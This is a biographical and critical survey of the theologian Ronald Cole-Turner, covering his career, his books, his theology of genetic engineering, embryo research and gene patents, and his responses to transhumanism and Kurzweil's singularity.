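# Ronald Cole-Turner: His Career and His Theology of Technology

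## Career, institutions and books

Ronald Cole-Turner (born 1948) is an American theologian and a minister of the United Church of Christ, a mainline Protestant denomination. For 25 years he taught theology and ethics at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, where he wrote about how Christians should view technologies that can alter human beings. According to the author's note *Ronald Cole-Turner* at the bookseller AbeBooks, readers know him mostly for his work on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Since retiring, he has turned his attention to psychedelic drugs.

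### Education and posts

Cole-Turner was born in Logansport, Indiana, on 22 December 1948 and comes from a preacher's family. He earned a BA in literature in 1971 from Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois. He then earned a Master of Divinity, the usual degree for ministers, in 1974 and a PhD in systematic theology in 1983, both from Princeton Theological Seminary. Systematic theology studies how Christian doctrines (creation, sin, salvation, last things) fit together.

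The United Church of Christ ordained Cole-Turner, and before he became a professor he served two pastorates in New York and spent three years as a campus minister at the technological university in Houghton, Michigan. He joined Memphis Theological Seminary in Tennessee as a professor of theology in 1985 and moved to Pittsburgh in 1996. Most of these dates come from the entry *Ronald Cole-Turner* in the Canterbury Dictionary of Hymnology, which includes him because he also wrote a hymn.

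Cole-Turner wrote the baptismal hymn "Child of Blessing, Child of Promise" in 1980, and Pilgrim Press published it in 1981. When the United Methodists added it to their hymnal in 1989, they left out two lines that seemed to refer to infant dedication, a rite their church does not recognize, according to the dictionary's article *Child of blessing, child of promise*. The Hymnary database's page on *Child of Blessing, Child of Promise* lists 20 books that include the hymn.

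In Pittsburgh he held the H. Parker Sharp chair of theology and ethics, whose holder relates both subjects to developments in science and technology. The seminary divides his time there into two periods in its profile *Professor Cole-Turner's Dedicates Career to the Intersection of Faith and Science* (sic). For the first ten years he worked on genetics, biotechnology and cloning, and brought these questions to students, many of whom had never met them before. One recurring issue was germline modification, which is a genetic change to eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations inherit. (The seminary also recalls, without giving a name or a date, that he once helped a controversial scientist escape from hostile reporters at a conference.)

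Around 2006 his scientific interest moved to transhumanism and human enhancement. Human enhancement means using drugs, genes or devices to raise human abilities above the normal range rather than to treat illness, as when an athlete takes drugs for stamina or, more futuristically, a healthy person gets a brain implant. He still published on his earlier subject after the move. His collection on germline modification came out in 2008, although he must have begun it earlier, since the organizers of a 2007 conference already listed it as forthcoming.

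Over the same period, his theological question broadened. He now asked whether Christians can tell one story of humanity, from its origins to its destiny, that is faithful to both Christian tradition and evolutionary science and has room for the technologies that may shape the human future. After nearly twenty years in Pittsburgh, he took a version of this question to a University of Geneva colloquium on eschatology, the theology of the final future of persons and the universe. "Christian eschatology isn't just about how the world ends," he told Pittsburgh Theological Seminary. Cole-Turner drew on recent findings about human origins and new tools for genetic modification, and asked how Christians should understand God's plan for a species with that past and that possible future.

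The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had tried to join evolution to a final union with God decades before Cole-Turner, and two chapters of a book that Cole-Turner edited in 2011 discuss Teilhard. The seminary, as Cole-Turner's employer, is therefore too generous in calling this question uncharted territory for the whole field of theology. It concedes in the same profile that after 15 years he had not "definitively cracked the case". He reported that the work had strengthened his belief in "the enduring validity of the claims of creedal orthodoxy", meaning the doctrines in the historic creeds, although his subjects might suggest a theologian eager to revise them.

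One of his last courses was a fall 2020 seminar called Humanity in a Scientific Age. It covered evolution, technology, the image of God and the Incarnation (the doctrine that God became human in Christ). One student, Jon Mathieu, usually called it "Cyborg Theology".

Pittsburgh Theological Seminary's accounts differ on when he then stopped teaching. *Professor Ron Cole-Turner Retires After 25 Years of Teaching* describes that fall as his final semester of teaching, with a sabbatical to follow. But the profile, written after the seminar, says he was about to begin his final semester, which would make it the spring of 2021. The profile is probably the better guide, since it was written just before that semester. A third announcement, which reported that the board had made him professor emeritus, puts his formal retirement at the end of the fall semester of 2021–22. The board seems to have voted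 on the title earlier in 2021. The dates are consistent if he stopped teaching in the spring, took his sabbatical and then retired, but only the retirement has a firm date.

He spent part of the sabbatical in California studying religious experience, which led to his writing on psychedelics. He also remained involved in his older subject. In 2023 he was second reader, one of three examiners, of Villegas (2023), *The desire to upload*, a Boston University doctoral dissertation on digital immortality, the hope of reproducing a person's mind inside a computer. Villegas compares that hope with the theologies of Teilhard and the German Protestant Jürgen Moltmann, and concludes that the real conflict between Christian theology and transhumanism is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history and directs it. On this view, a Christian who expects little divine intervention has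 much to discuss with transhumanists. Cole-Turner's approval as a reader certifies that the work merits a doctorate and is not evidence that he shares its conclusion. The other two examiners were Wesley Wildman, a philosopher and theologian who supervised the project, and James Hughes, a sociologist who has surveyed transhumanists about their religious beliefs.

### Societies and boards

Outside the seminary, Cole-Turner held posts in three organizations that all received money from the philanthropist John Templeton. Jordan explains in *The Theological Significance of the History of Science* that Templeton funded work on science and religion partly because of his view of the history of science. He thought the older, mechanical picture of nature had made God seem distant, while newer discoveries of nature's complexity and unpredictability implied a God closely involved in it. The John Templeton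 Foundation funds research and debate on science and religion. Cole-Turner sat on its advisory board, whose members do not have to share Templeton's theology, and was a member in 2007 according to the Metanexus Institute's conference page *Speakers*.

The International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR) is a learned society first conceived within that same advisory board. Gregersen, who took part in its founding and later became its president, recounts the history in *ISSR After More than 20 Years*. The foundation paid for the first years and for legal help, and some 200 people met at the inaugural conference in Granada, Spain, in August 2002. The organizers chose Granada partly because Jews, Christians and Muslims had once lived and argued there together, which mattered more after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The society started with 97 fellows. According to the ISSR, it now has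 more than 400, including atheists and believers of several faiths, and admits new fellows only by invitation. Its current president, the historian of science Edward Larson, writes in his statement for the ISSR that he wants it to represent this diversity "without making it a pugilist for any viewpoint".

Cole-Turner was a founding member of the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR). He was a vice president by the time of the Geneva colloquium, around 2015, and still held the office when the seminary announced his emeritus title. He has also served on the executive committee, which the directory entry *ISSR* lists under an earlier president, Michael Reiss. His most visible job has been organizing the society's sessions at the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, a large gathering of North American scholars of religion. The AAR's 2023 program page *International Society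 for Science and Religion* names him as a chair alongside Reiss, and Gregersen thanks him for the work a year later.

The seminary lists Cole-Turner as a member of the "advisory board" of the Metanexus Institute, which in 2007 called the body its Academic Board. The institute grew out of an email list on science and religion that William Grassie, who taught at Temple University in Philadelphia, started in 1997, and it became a center with its own conferences and grant programs. The Metanexus Institute's *History* records a $3 million expansion grant from the Templeton Foundation in 2002, and the institute also ran a lecture program for the foundation. It was at its largest while Cole-Turner was writing on genetics and turning to enhancement. It closed its Philadelphia office in 2011, and from 2014 its board focused on preserving an archive of about 6,500 essays, reviews and other pieces.

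### Books

Cole-Turner has written or edited ten books. He wrote three alone and one with a co-author, and he edited or co-edited the other six, all collections.

The first, *The New Genesis* (1993), dates from his Memphis years. A reviewer for the journal Zygon wrote that theologians who write about genetic engineering tend either to accuse scientists of "playing God" or to welcome the technology as one of God's gifts, and placed Cole-Turner in the second group. He wrote *Pastoral Genetics* (1996), a more practical book, with Brent Waters, an ethicist who later directed a center for ethics at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary. It is for clergy who counsel people through difficult pregnancies.

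Three collections on cloning and embryos followed. *Human Cloning* (1997) contains twelve non-technical essays. In *Beyond Cloning* (2001), ethicists, theologians and scientists cover a wider range of topics, including stem cells, germline modification and gene therapy for fetuses, and they disagree with one another. *God and the Embryo* (2003), which he edited with Waters, has liberal Protestant, evangelical, Catholic and Jewish contributors. It also reprints official statements on the subject, including the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution and the call by Cole-Turner's own denomination for federally funded stem cell research. Three of the contributors (Waters, Laurie Zoloth and Kevin FitzGerald) also joined him on a panel at the National Press Club in Washington. The Pew Research Center's *Moral Status of the Human Embryo* is the transcript of that panel. *Design and Destiny* (2008)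 is the last of these books on genetics.

*Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011) brought together twelve authors, including Waters again and the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters. The publisher quotes Philip Clayton, then dean of Claremont School of Theology, who called it "the most important Christian debate on transhumanism that I have ever read". The quote is promotional, and Clayton has served with Cole-Turner on the ISSR's executive committee, but the book does include theologians who disagree about enhancement. *The End of Adam and Eve* (2016) is about human evolution. *Christian Perspectives on Transhumanism and the Church* (2018) is a sequel of sorts to the 2011 book, written for congregations and edited with Steve Donaldson, who directs the computer science program at Samford University. In his latest book, *Psychedelics and Christian Faith* (2025), Cole-Turner asks whether theology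 can learn anything new from psychedelic science.

| Year | Title | Role | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *The New Genesis: Theology and the Genetic Revolution* | Author | Westminster John Knox Press | Goals and limits for changing living things genetically |
| 1996 | *Pastoral Genetics: Theology and Care at the Beginning of Life* | Co-author, with Brent Waters | Pilgrim Press | Genetics and difficult pregnancies, for clergy |
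| 1997 | *Human Cloning: Religious Responses* | Editor | Westminster John Knox Press | Whether human cloning is morally acceptable |
| 2001 | *Beyond Cloning: Religion and the Remaking of Humanity* | Editor | Trinity Press International | Cloning, stem cells and gene therapy |
| 2003 | *God and the Embryo: Religious Voices on Stem Cells and Cloning* | Co-editor, with Brent Waters | Georgetown University Press | The moral status of embryos and research on them |
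| 2008 | *Design and Destiny: Jewish and Christian Perspectives on Human Germline Modification* | Editor | MIT Press | Inherited genetic changes in the light of religious teaching |
| 2011 | *Transhumanism and Transcendence: Christian Hope in an Age of Technological Enhancement* | Editor | Georgetown University Press | Theological responses to transhumanism |
| 2016 | *The End of Adam and Eve: Theology and the Science of Human Origins* | Author | TheologyPlus Publishing | Human evolution and what it means for theology |
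| 2018 | *Christian Perspectives on Transhumanism and the Church: Chips in the Brain, Immortality, and the World of Tomorrow* | Co-editor, with Steve Donaldson | Palgrave Macmillan | Technology and spiritual change in church life |
| 2025 | *Psychedelics and Christian Faith: Exploring an Unexpected Pathway to Healing and Spirituality* | Author | Cascade Books | Psychedelic experience and Christian spirituality |

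The seminary credited him with eight books in its notice of his retirement. That count is correct through 2016, the year of the latest book the notice mentions, so the seminary seems to have overlooked the 2018 volume. The 2025 book had not yet been published.

Other notices contain errors that can mislead readers looking for his books. The subtitle of the 2011 collection ends in "Technological Enhancement", but ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists, and the biographical note at Hymnary both give "Technological Advancement" and call Cole-Turner the book's author, though he edited it. Georgetown University Press, in its note on the editors of *God and the Embryo*, gives "Religious Perspectives" instead of "Religious Responses" in the 1997 title. *Beyond Cloning* is sometimes dated 2000 because one bookseller's listing gives December of that year, while library catalogs use the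 copyright date of 2001.

For anyone who wants to know what Cole-Turner himself thinks, his role in each book matters more than these details. The collections include people who disagree with him, so a line from one of the books may well come from an opponent. In the 2003 volume, he gives his own views in an opening essay on religion and research and in a later chapter, "Principles and Politics", on how to get past the deadlock over the embryo. In the 2011 volume, he wrote the introduction and the final chapter.

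## Genetic engineering, cloning and the repair of nature

### The church debate over genetic engineering

In 1983 about 60 American religious leaders asked Congress to ban genetic engineering of the human germline. Christianity Today reported in *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* that they included Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority and Jim Wallis of Sojourners, a Christian group on the left. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who directed the Foundation on Economic Trends, wrote their resolution. He argued that the human gene pool is strong partly because it is diverse, so tampering with it might lead to extinction. He also compared talk of superior genes to Hitler's dream of an Aryan race, and asked whom society would appoint to "play God".

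The leader of the United Church of Christ, Cole-Turner's denomination, signed too, according to Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering*. Six years later the denomination's national assembly, the General Synod, adopted a friendlier pronouncement, "The Church and Genetic Engineering", which Christianity Today, in *Missouri Synod Lutherans Seek Harmony*, described as a cautious endorsement. The delegates admitted that people could misuse the technology, but held that "the greater immorality would be for the church to stifle or ignore" its promise. They remained wary of germline changes and asked for public discussion first. That same summer the World Council of Churches (1989) called for strict international controls on the release of engineered organisms.

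In 1991 Cole-Turner published "Genetics and the Church", a commentary on the pronouncement, in the journal *Prism*. He had described the problem that interested him in 1987. Christians who want to see their work as cooperation with God, he wrote in *Is Genetic Engineering Co-Creation?*, "must have some sense of what God intends". He tried to say what God intends in *The New Genesis* (1993).

### The argument of *The New Genesis*

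The core of the book is an argument in four steps:

1. Evolution cannot tell human beings how to redirect evolution.
2. Jesus healed the sick, and so changed the course of nature.
3. Jesus expresses God's purposes, so nature is not wholly as God intends.
4. Human beings may therefore alter nature, provided they do it in the service of God's work of healing and creating.

Cole-Turner first argues that evolution offers no clear measure of progress, so it cannot supply goals for people who hope to work out where it is heading and help it along. For example, a large brain can process more information, but a large head makes birth more dangerous and so lowers the rate of reproduction. He concludes, "Nature will not guide us in the right way to act on nature." He takes his goal instead from the Westminster Shorter Catechism, a seventeenth-century Protestant summary of doctrine, which teaches that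 human beings exist to glorify God and enjoy him forever. He interprets working for God's glory as taking part in God's redemptive and creative work.

The healing stories then tell him something about what God wants, at least for human health. If the world were exactly as God intends, he argues, nobody would have the right to alter it. But Jesus did alter it. In 1994 Cole-Turner sharpened this into a dilemma. Either Jesus defied God when he healed, in which case all our technological changes to nature are equally defiant, or something in nature itself runs against God's intentions. (One could escape by saying that the God who made nature and the God of Jesus are two opposed powers. This is Marcionism, which the early church condemned as a heresy.)

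Cole-Turner chooses the second option and uses "the disorder of nature" to mean whatever in nature is contrary to the creator's intentions. He thinks this disorder was present before any human sin. Creation is "good yet disordered" from the start, and so are human beings, who inherit tendencies to aggression and altruism that evolved together. He therefore does not need the Fall to explain this disorder. The Fall is the doctrine that human disobedience, told as the story of Adam and Eve, brought sin (and on some views suffering and death) into a good creation. He already outlines here the rejection of a historical Adam that he developed at length in 2016.

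The book also tries to answer the common objection that genes are too sacred to touch. Genetic engineers use enzymes that cut and join DNA, and viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry it between cells. All of these existed for millions of years before anyone used them in a laboratory.

If one grants the Christian premises, this is a good argument that altering nature is not wrong in itself. It is weaker on who may do it and how far they may go. Jesus' authority to heal does not obviously pass to a biotechnology company, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that human beings are called to take part in God's work. Because the people Jesus healed were sick, their stories support gene therapy much better than they support engineering new crops or taller children. For those, Cole-Turner has to rely on the more open-ended idea of sharing in God's creativity.

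### Why he avoided "co-creation"

Several theologians of the time, including the Lutheran Philip Hefner, called human beings "created co-creators", meaning creatures whom God made to take part in creating. In a review of Victoria Lorrimar's *Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology*, Cole-Turner (2023) explains that we are "created" because God made us through evolution, like any other creature, and "co-creators" because we alone can add to the ongoing creation through technology. Hefner thought our purpose was "to birth the future that is most wholesome" for the nature that produced us. On this view, bioengineers are doing what God meant people to do, so the charge of "playing God" is no longer a strong objection.

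At the end of *The New Genesis*, Cole-Turner finds the word "co-creation" inadequate. He prefers to start with God as the worker and uses the Bible's images of God as gardener, potter and builder. People who plant or build may come to see that they are taking part in work God is already doing. He even suggests, as a metaphor, that God does genetic engineering, because the natural recombination of genes made evolution fast enough to produce us.

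The theologian Nancy Howell, in a talk that Counterbalance reports in *Feminist & Process Theodicies*, counts Cole-Turner as someone who uses co-creation "in a modified form". She says he holds that creation "must be joined with redemption", so that people who make things also take part in repairing them. She is probably right that he and Hefner are close on what human beings may do. Cole-Turner's version has the advantage of keeping his 1987 question in view. Calling people co-creators gives them a status but does little to establish which creations God would welcome, and picturing God as a gardener does not settle that either.

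### The exchange with Denis Alexander

Denis Alexander, an immunologist at the Babraham Institute in Cambridge, wrote the most detailed criticism of the book in a review for Zygon in September 1994. He liked the final chapter and agreed that the healing miracles justify using genetics against disease. But he thought the theology around them was unclear, and he made four main complaints.

- **Disorder.** Cole-Turner never says what standard of order nature falls short of. Calling inherited inclinations "good" or "evil" also looks like an attempt to get ethics out of biology, which the book itself had ruled out.
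- **Redemption.** The book uses this word constantly and does not define it. In the New Testament it means deliverance at a price, the price being Christ's death. Alexander was surprised to find no mention of Romans 8, where Paul describes creation waiting to be freed from decay.
- **Stewardship.** The idea that God entrusted the earth to human care has been central to Christian thinking about nature, and it is missing.
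- **Behaviour.** The book assumes that genes shape people's characters, for which Alexander saw not "a scrap of evidence".

Alexander also suggested an alternative view, that human disobedience did not directly change nature but estranged people from God and turned them from good stewards into bad ones. On this view, people who were redeemed would look after the rest of creation.

In his reply in the same issue, Cole-Turner treats the complaints about genes and redemption as one disagreement. "People are part of nature," he writes, so redemption that excluded biology would leave out much of what we are. He accuses Alexander of a hidden dualism in which only a disembodied psyche needs saving. He thinks modern theology has favoured legal and psychological pictures of redemption and neglected biological ones, such as new birth and healing. He calls Alexander "a Pelagian with a Fall" and himself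 "an Augustinian without a Fall". Augustine taught that everyone is born with a damaged nature, and his opponent Pelagius denied it. Cole-Turner agrees with Augustine that human nature is damaged, but attributes the damage to Darwinian evolution instead of Adam.

Calling Alexander a Pelagian is unfair, because Pelagius is remembered for trusting human effort and Alexander's review includes a long passage on rescue through the cross. Alexander's doubts about behaviour genetics also rested on the difficulty of interpreting twin studies. Cole-Turner was guessing when he traced those doubts to theology, as he partly admits.

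As evidence on behaviour, Cole-Turner cited two studies from 1993, adding that both were controversial and needed replication. They have fared differently.

One finding concerned a Dutch family in which several men were impulsively aggressive and had borderline intellectual disability. All five affected men carried a mutation that cuts short the protein monoamine oxidase A, according to *Investigation of Electrostatic Effects on Enyzme Catalysis*. (Cole-Turner's reply calls the protein a neurotransmitter, but it is an enzyme that breaks neurotransmitters down.) The finding has held up as a description of a rare disorder, now called Brunner syndrome. In *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome*, Gravagno, Bellini and colleagues (2026) found only 24 relevant articles, and the new patient they describe has a disabling mutation in the gene but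 no overt aggression. So one broken gene can severely disturb behaviour, though not always in the same way, and the syndrome reveals little about why ordinary people differ in temperament.

The other study, by Dean Hamer and colleagues, linked male homosexuality to markers in a region of the X chromosome called Xq28. That result is much shakier. *Genome-Wide Linkage Study Meta-Analysis of Male Sexual Orientation* (Sanders, Beecham and colleagues, 2021), which Hamer co-authored, pooled his families with a larger and newer set. Xq28 was still one of the two highest peaks, mostly because of the newer families, but when the team added a third dataset, nothing reached genome-wide significance. The broader claim that genes have some influence has stronger support. *Large-Scale GWAS Reveals Insights into the Genetic Architecture of Same-Sex Sexual Behavior* (Ganna, Verweij and colleagues, 2019)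 studied 477,522 people and found five locations in the genome associated with same-sex sexual behaviour. Together, all the variants tested accounted for 8 to 25% of the variation in that behaviour.

Cole-Turner was therefore right about the "scrap of evidence". Alexander was closer to the truth in warning that engineering specific behaviours was highly speculative, since no single gene produces them.

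Cole-Turner answers the theological objections less well. He makes redemption somewhat clearer by insisting that it includes the body, although he still does not say what it consists of. He does not defend the absence of stewardship. On disorder, he answers that he had defined it at length as whatever is contrary to the creator's intentions. But Alexander had asked for a standard, and the definition does not provide one without a way to recognize those intentions. The healing stories help with leprosy or blindness, but not with deciding which inherited temperaments are contrary to God's intentions.

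Howell finds the same weakness in Cole-Turner's treatment of genetic defects, which she says he compares to the conditions Jesus healed, including deafness. But many Deaf people regard deafness as a gift, and some have used prenatal testing to have deaf children. Past scientists and theologians also classed femaleness and race as defects. Howell's hardest example is the supposed "gay gene", which raises the question of whether gay people suffer because of their genes or because of the people who attack them. Cole-Turner had cited Hamer's study only to show that genes affect behaviour, and his reply does not call homosexuality a disorder. But his theory locates moral disorder in our inherited biology, so it needs a way to tell a disorder from a difference, and he had not supplied one.

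### Gene patents

In May 1995 Rifkin brought religious leaders together again to oppose patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. According to Friend's *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*, about 185 people signed the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting, including 91 Catholic bishops. The signers reasoned that God created humans and animals, so nobody should patent them as human inventions. *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes*, in the Roanoke Times, quoted Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention calling gene patenting a "usurpation of ownership rights of the sovereign of the universe". Scientists warned that a ban could halt research on lifesaving treatments.

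Cole-Turner replied in "Religion and Gene Patenting", published in *Science* on 6 October 1995. His argument in *The New Genesis* already gave him little reason to accept that genes are sacred. If bacteria and viruses have always cut and moved DNA, then DNA has no special holiness that a patent could violate.

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters made a similar case in *Patenting Life*, published in First Things. He wrote that only God is sacred, not nature, and that the signers were wrong to set God's creative work against human creativity. He also said they misunderstood the law, because the patent office patents inventions, not what already exists in nature. That distinction was less clear in practice. Friend, a Catholic bishop, pointed to a 1991 patent on human bone marrow stem cells, which he described as the first on an unaltered part of the body. The Supreme Court did not rule until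 2013 that isolating a natural gene does not make it a patentable invention.

Other objections did not depend on the belief that DNA is sacred. In a companion article in First Things, opponents of gene patents argued that American patent law could not cope with possible abuses of human genetic material. They mentioned the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, who planned to sell jewellery containing copies of Elvis Presley's genes. Cole-Turner also took concerns about commerce seriously, and his later rules for embryo research included a ban on profit.

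### Suffering and the limits of repair

The clergy for whom Cole-Turner and Waters wrote *Pastoral Genetics* (1996) faced the more painful question of what a minister can say about a God who allows genetic disease. Counterbalance's *Theological Perspectives on Genetics* reports a talk on this question that Cole-Turner gave after moving to Pittsburgh. He described three theodicies, or attempts to reconcile God's goodness with suffering, and connected each with an attitude to technology.

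The theodicy that goes back to Augustine traces suffering to the Fall. It encourages people to see technology as repair, and in the seventeenth century Francis Bacon urged science to undo the Fall's effects. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, thought that creation began unfinished and that Adam and Eve were like children who still had to grow. Once people combined this view with Darwin's ideas, Cole-Turner says, they could imagine improving human beings almost without end. In the third theodicy, God shares suffering on the cross rather than explaining it.

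Cole-Turner puts his hope in the God who suffers. Medicine can treat diseases and relieve pain, he says, but suffering also comes from loving people we can lose, and it is "a dangerous illusion" to try to remove it altogether. He wants compassion and technology side by side, and warns against attempts to "remake Eden or exceed Eden". His tone differs noticeably from that of *The New Genesis*, where he had pictured "redemptive technology" as remaking a garden out of a wilderness. The two views are consistent, since one can repair a great deal without expecting to finish. But by 1994, when he described himself as an Augustinian, he had become warier of where the idea of repair might lead.

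### Cloning, embryos and germline modification

*Human Cloning* (1997) considers whether Christians could ever accept the cloning of a person. Cole-Turner's contributors ranged from the conservative Baptist Albert Mohler to the physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne, and most found the prospect at least very troubling. In "Shall We Clone?", a review of the book for *First Things*, the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender singles out Waters's argument that a family should be a place of "unconditional belonging", which parents put at risk when they order a child to specification. Peters also saw dangers but welcomed the wider choice.

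In his own closing chapter, Cole-Turner was reluctant to endorse cloning to produce a child. On the whole he supported cloning embryos for research, up to 14 days of development and after much fuller public debate. Until about that point an embryo can still split into twins, which some take as a sign that no individual is yet present. Meilaender questioned what advocates could mean by promising to treat the embryo with "respect" if they create it for their own purposes and then destroy it.

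Meilaender and Cole-Turner both testified in the Protestant session of a May 1999 hearing on stem cells held by the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the federal government (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1999). Cole-Turner spoke for himself and for positions his church had taken, and his testimony appears in the commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (2000). He supported federal money for stem cell research, again on condition that public discussion came first. He called this view of a public society "an article of faith with us" and traced it to his church's history of congregational decision-making. He also asked how poor people would share in the benefits.

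Demetrios Demopulos, a Greek Orthodox priest, told the same hearing that making embryonic stem cell lines was immoral because it ended human lives. Cole-Turner later included him in *Beyond Cloning* (2001), along with the Catholic ethicist Lisa Sowle Cahill, the gene therapy physician Kenneth Culver, and Meilaender, who argued against cloning. The book is about how religion should respond to the new technologies as a group. Cole-Turner had urged the commission to consider them together because their combination offered "a wholly unprecedented level of control" over health, lifespan and offspring. His opening chapter is called "Era of Biological Control".

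*God and the Embryo* (2003) discusses what an embryo is and what researchers may do with it. Peters and Gaymon Bennett plead for the patients whom research might help, while Robert Song argues that someone willing to kill what may be a person is willing to kill a person. Cole-Turner gave his fullest answer to the question in a talk at a colloquy where Song and Waters also spoke. He says an embryo has "relative value", more than human cells and less than a person. People who hold this middle view must show what it means in practice, and he proposes six conditions that every project must meet. Researchers may work on embryos only in the dish and for no more than 14 days. They need a federal licence with full public disclosure, and they may use no more embryos than necessary. Nobody may profit financially. The work must either answer basic questions about human embryos that other species cannot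 answer, or promise a compelling medical advance.

He would apply these rules to private as well as public research, and would allow embryos made specifically for research. He could find no compelling reason to exclude cloned ones. He also rejected President George W. Bush's policy of funding work on stem cell lines only if they came from embryos destroyed before 9 August 2001, arguing that the date makes no moral difference to the embryo.

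The six conditions give some content to the word Meilaender considers empty, since a scientist who obeyed them all would treat embryos quite differently from ordinary tissue. They would not satisfy Meilaender, because the embryo still dies for someone else's benefit. Cole-Turner's deeper reason for restraint concerns the human future rather than the individual embryo. Technology can reach that future through the embryo in the dish, which he says represents "not a person but our future".

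This is why germline modification mattered so much to him. In *Design and Destiny* (2008) he asked Jewish and Christian scholars whether their traditions could accept it. Several argued that their traditions could accept it for therapy under certain conditions, while one Protestant contribution rejected it outright. Cole-Turner's position had been fairly steady since the 1990s. In 1997 his church's genetics committee declined to oppose germline experiments categorically, but insisted on broad public support and on oversight of privately funded work. He quoted this with approval to the federal commission. In the embryo talk he said germline changes might bring great benefits and would certainly bring great risks.

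## Transhumanism as a Christian idea

### From healing to enhancement

In the 1990s theologians mostly asked what right people had to change the DNA of other creatures, but over the following decades they began to ask whether people may redesign themselves. Cole-Turner describes this shift in his 2023 review of Victoria Lorrimar's *Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology*. He wonders whether Hefner's "created co-creator" now becomes a "created self-creator", and whether people whom God created should attempt this. He calls the book the best study of Hefner's phrase so far, and especially likes Lorrimar's use of J. R. R. Tolkien, who described writing stories as "sub-creation" because the human share is so small beside God's. Lorrimar admits that her revised idea of co-creation does not lead to quick answers about particular enhancements, and Cole-Turner offers none in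 the review.

Cole-Turner was already writing about changes to human beings in the 1990s, when he worked on gene therapy, cloning and the germline. Around 2006, the purpose of the changes he discussed shifted from healing to enhancement. He had earlier justified altering nature by pointing to Jesus' healings, but these offer little support for making a well person live to 200. For that he needed a Christian doctrine about people becoming more than they have ever been, and he found one in theosis, the teaching that God changes human beings so that they share in God's life.

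### *Transhumanism and Transcendence*

When the 2011 collection came out, Cole-Turner (2011) put its challenge bluntly in the blog post *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"*: "Religion promises but technology delivers, so who needs religion anymore?" Christians promise a life beyond this one, while researchers on ageing are trying to help people live longer. Cole-Turner cares less about whether the researchers will succeed than about where people place their hopes, and he asks whether technology teaches us to "settle for too little".

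*Transhumanism and Transcendence* includes differing views on how much enhancement to accept. Karen Lebacqz, among the most open to it, sees "reason to embrace enhancement that takes away pain, death, and limits" because Jesus raised Lazarus from the dead and the Book of Revelation describes a future without death. Kyle Hubbard (2012), reviewing the book for *Christian Scholar's Review*, rightly objects that we cannot use a miracle and a vision of the end to decide which technologies to accept now.

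Others are more critical. Ted Peters doubts that transhumanists can leave sin behind. Brent Waters treats transhumanism as a rival religion of salvation, with a contempt for the body like that of the ancient Manicheans, who thought matter evil. Michael Spezio, a theologian who also does neuroscience research, discusses suppressing soldiers' emotions to protect them from post-traumatic stress. He argues that such soldiers would probably respond worse to wounded comrades and cope worse with civilian life. Gerald McKenny shares the transhumanists' frustration with human weakness, but thinks people can overcome it only by receiving a gift from God through the natural capacities they already have.

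Hubbard thought the introduction failed to explain why Christians should care about a movement with only a few thousand adherents. That is a fair criticism of the introduction, but membership is a poor measure of the subject's importance, because far more people take drugs to improve their performance or hope to put off old age than call themselves transhumanists.

Alex Carr (2015), a doctoral student at Dallas Theological Seminary, praised the contributors for trying to understand transhumanists before answering them. Based on a conservative reading of the Bible, he objected that all the contributors accept evolution and that the book uses Genesis inconsistently. It appeals to Genesis when it says that God made people in his image, but it also contains the claim that "Redemption trumps Creation and Fall", which leaves room for enhancement. But the two statements come from different chapters,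 and contributors to a collection are free to disagree.

In the closing chapter, Cole-Turner accepts the transhumanists' premise that human beings have evolved, are still changing and may be open to change by technology, but he disagrees with them about what life is for. Transhumanists want to defeat death, whereas Christians believe that "by losing our lives, we gain true life".

### The singularity and the rapture

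The most ambitious transhumanist hope is the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Cole-Turner welcomed the idea in a 2008 conference paper, *Technology and Eschatology*. He wrote that it would be "too simple" to call the Singularity God, but that a creative power was emerging, and that for monotheists "creative power can only be one". This argument proves too much, because if all creative power is God's, then so is the power of a laboratory that invents a new poison, and the argument gives no grounds for objecting to it.

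Four years later Cole-Turner was more detached. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), published in Zygon, compares the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, with three popular evangelical writers, whom Cole-Turner chose for their influence on what ordinary American Christians believe. Hal Lindsey, in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), treats biblical prophecy as a timetable for the end of the world. Rick Warren wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*, which sold over 30 million copies. Rob Bell, in *Love Wins* (2011), questions whether a loving God would create billions of people only to send them to hell.

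He asks what will change, what will cause the change, and in what stages it will come.

| Writer | What changes | What causes it | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Believers get new bodies, and in the end God remakes the universe down to its atoms | God, in conflict with Satan | The rapture (Christ takes believers up from the earth), seven years of tribulation, Christ's thousand-year reign, a last revolt, a new heaven and earth |
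| Warren | People's moral character | God | A life of preparation on earth, then eternity, with no dates |
| Bell | This world, which God renews and joins to heaven | God, with human partners | No timetable, and people can still accept God's love after death |
| Kurzweil | Matter becomes intelligent, first in one region and then throughout the universe | Human technology, then superhuman intelligence | Faster technology, uploaded minds, the singularity, an intelligent universe, perhaps new universes |

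Cole-Turner finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. He also finds a counterpart to the rapture in Kurzweil's speculation that advanced civilizations fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave the universe.

Kurzweil expects the singularity itself within a generation, in 2045, but intelligence would then have to spread across space, which could take far longer. If the singularity is a point beyond which nobody can see, Kurzweil should not be able to describe what comes after it, yet he does so at length.

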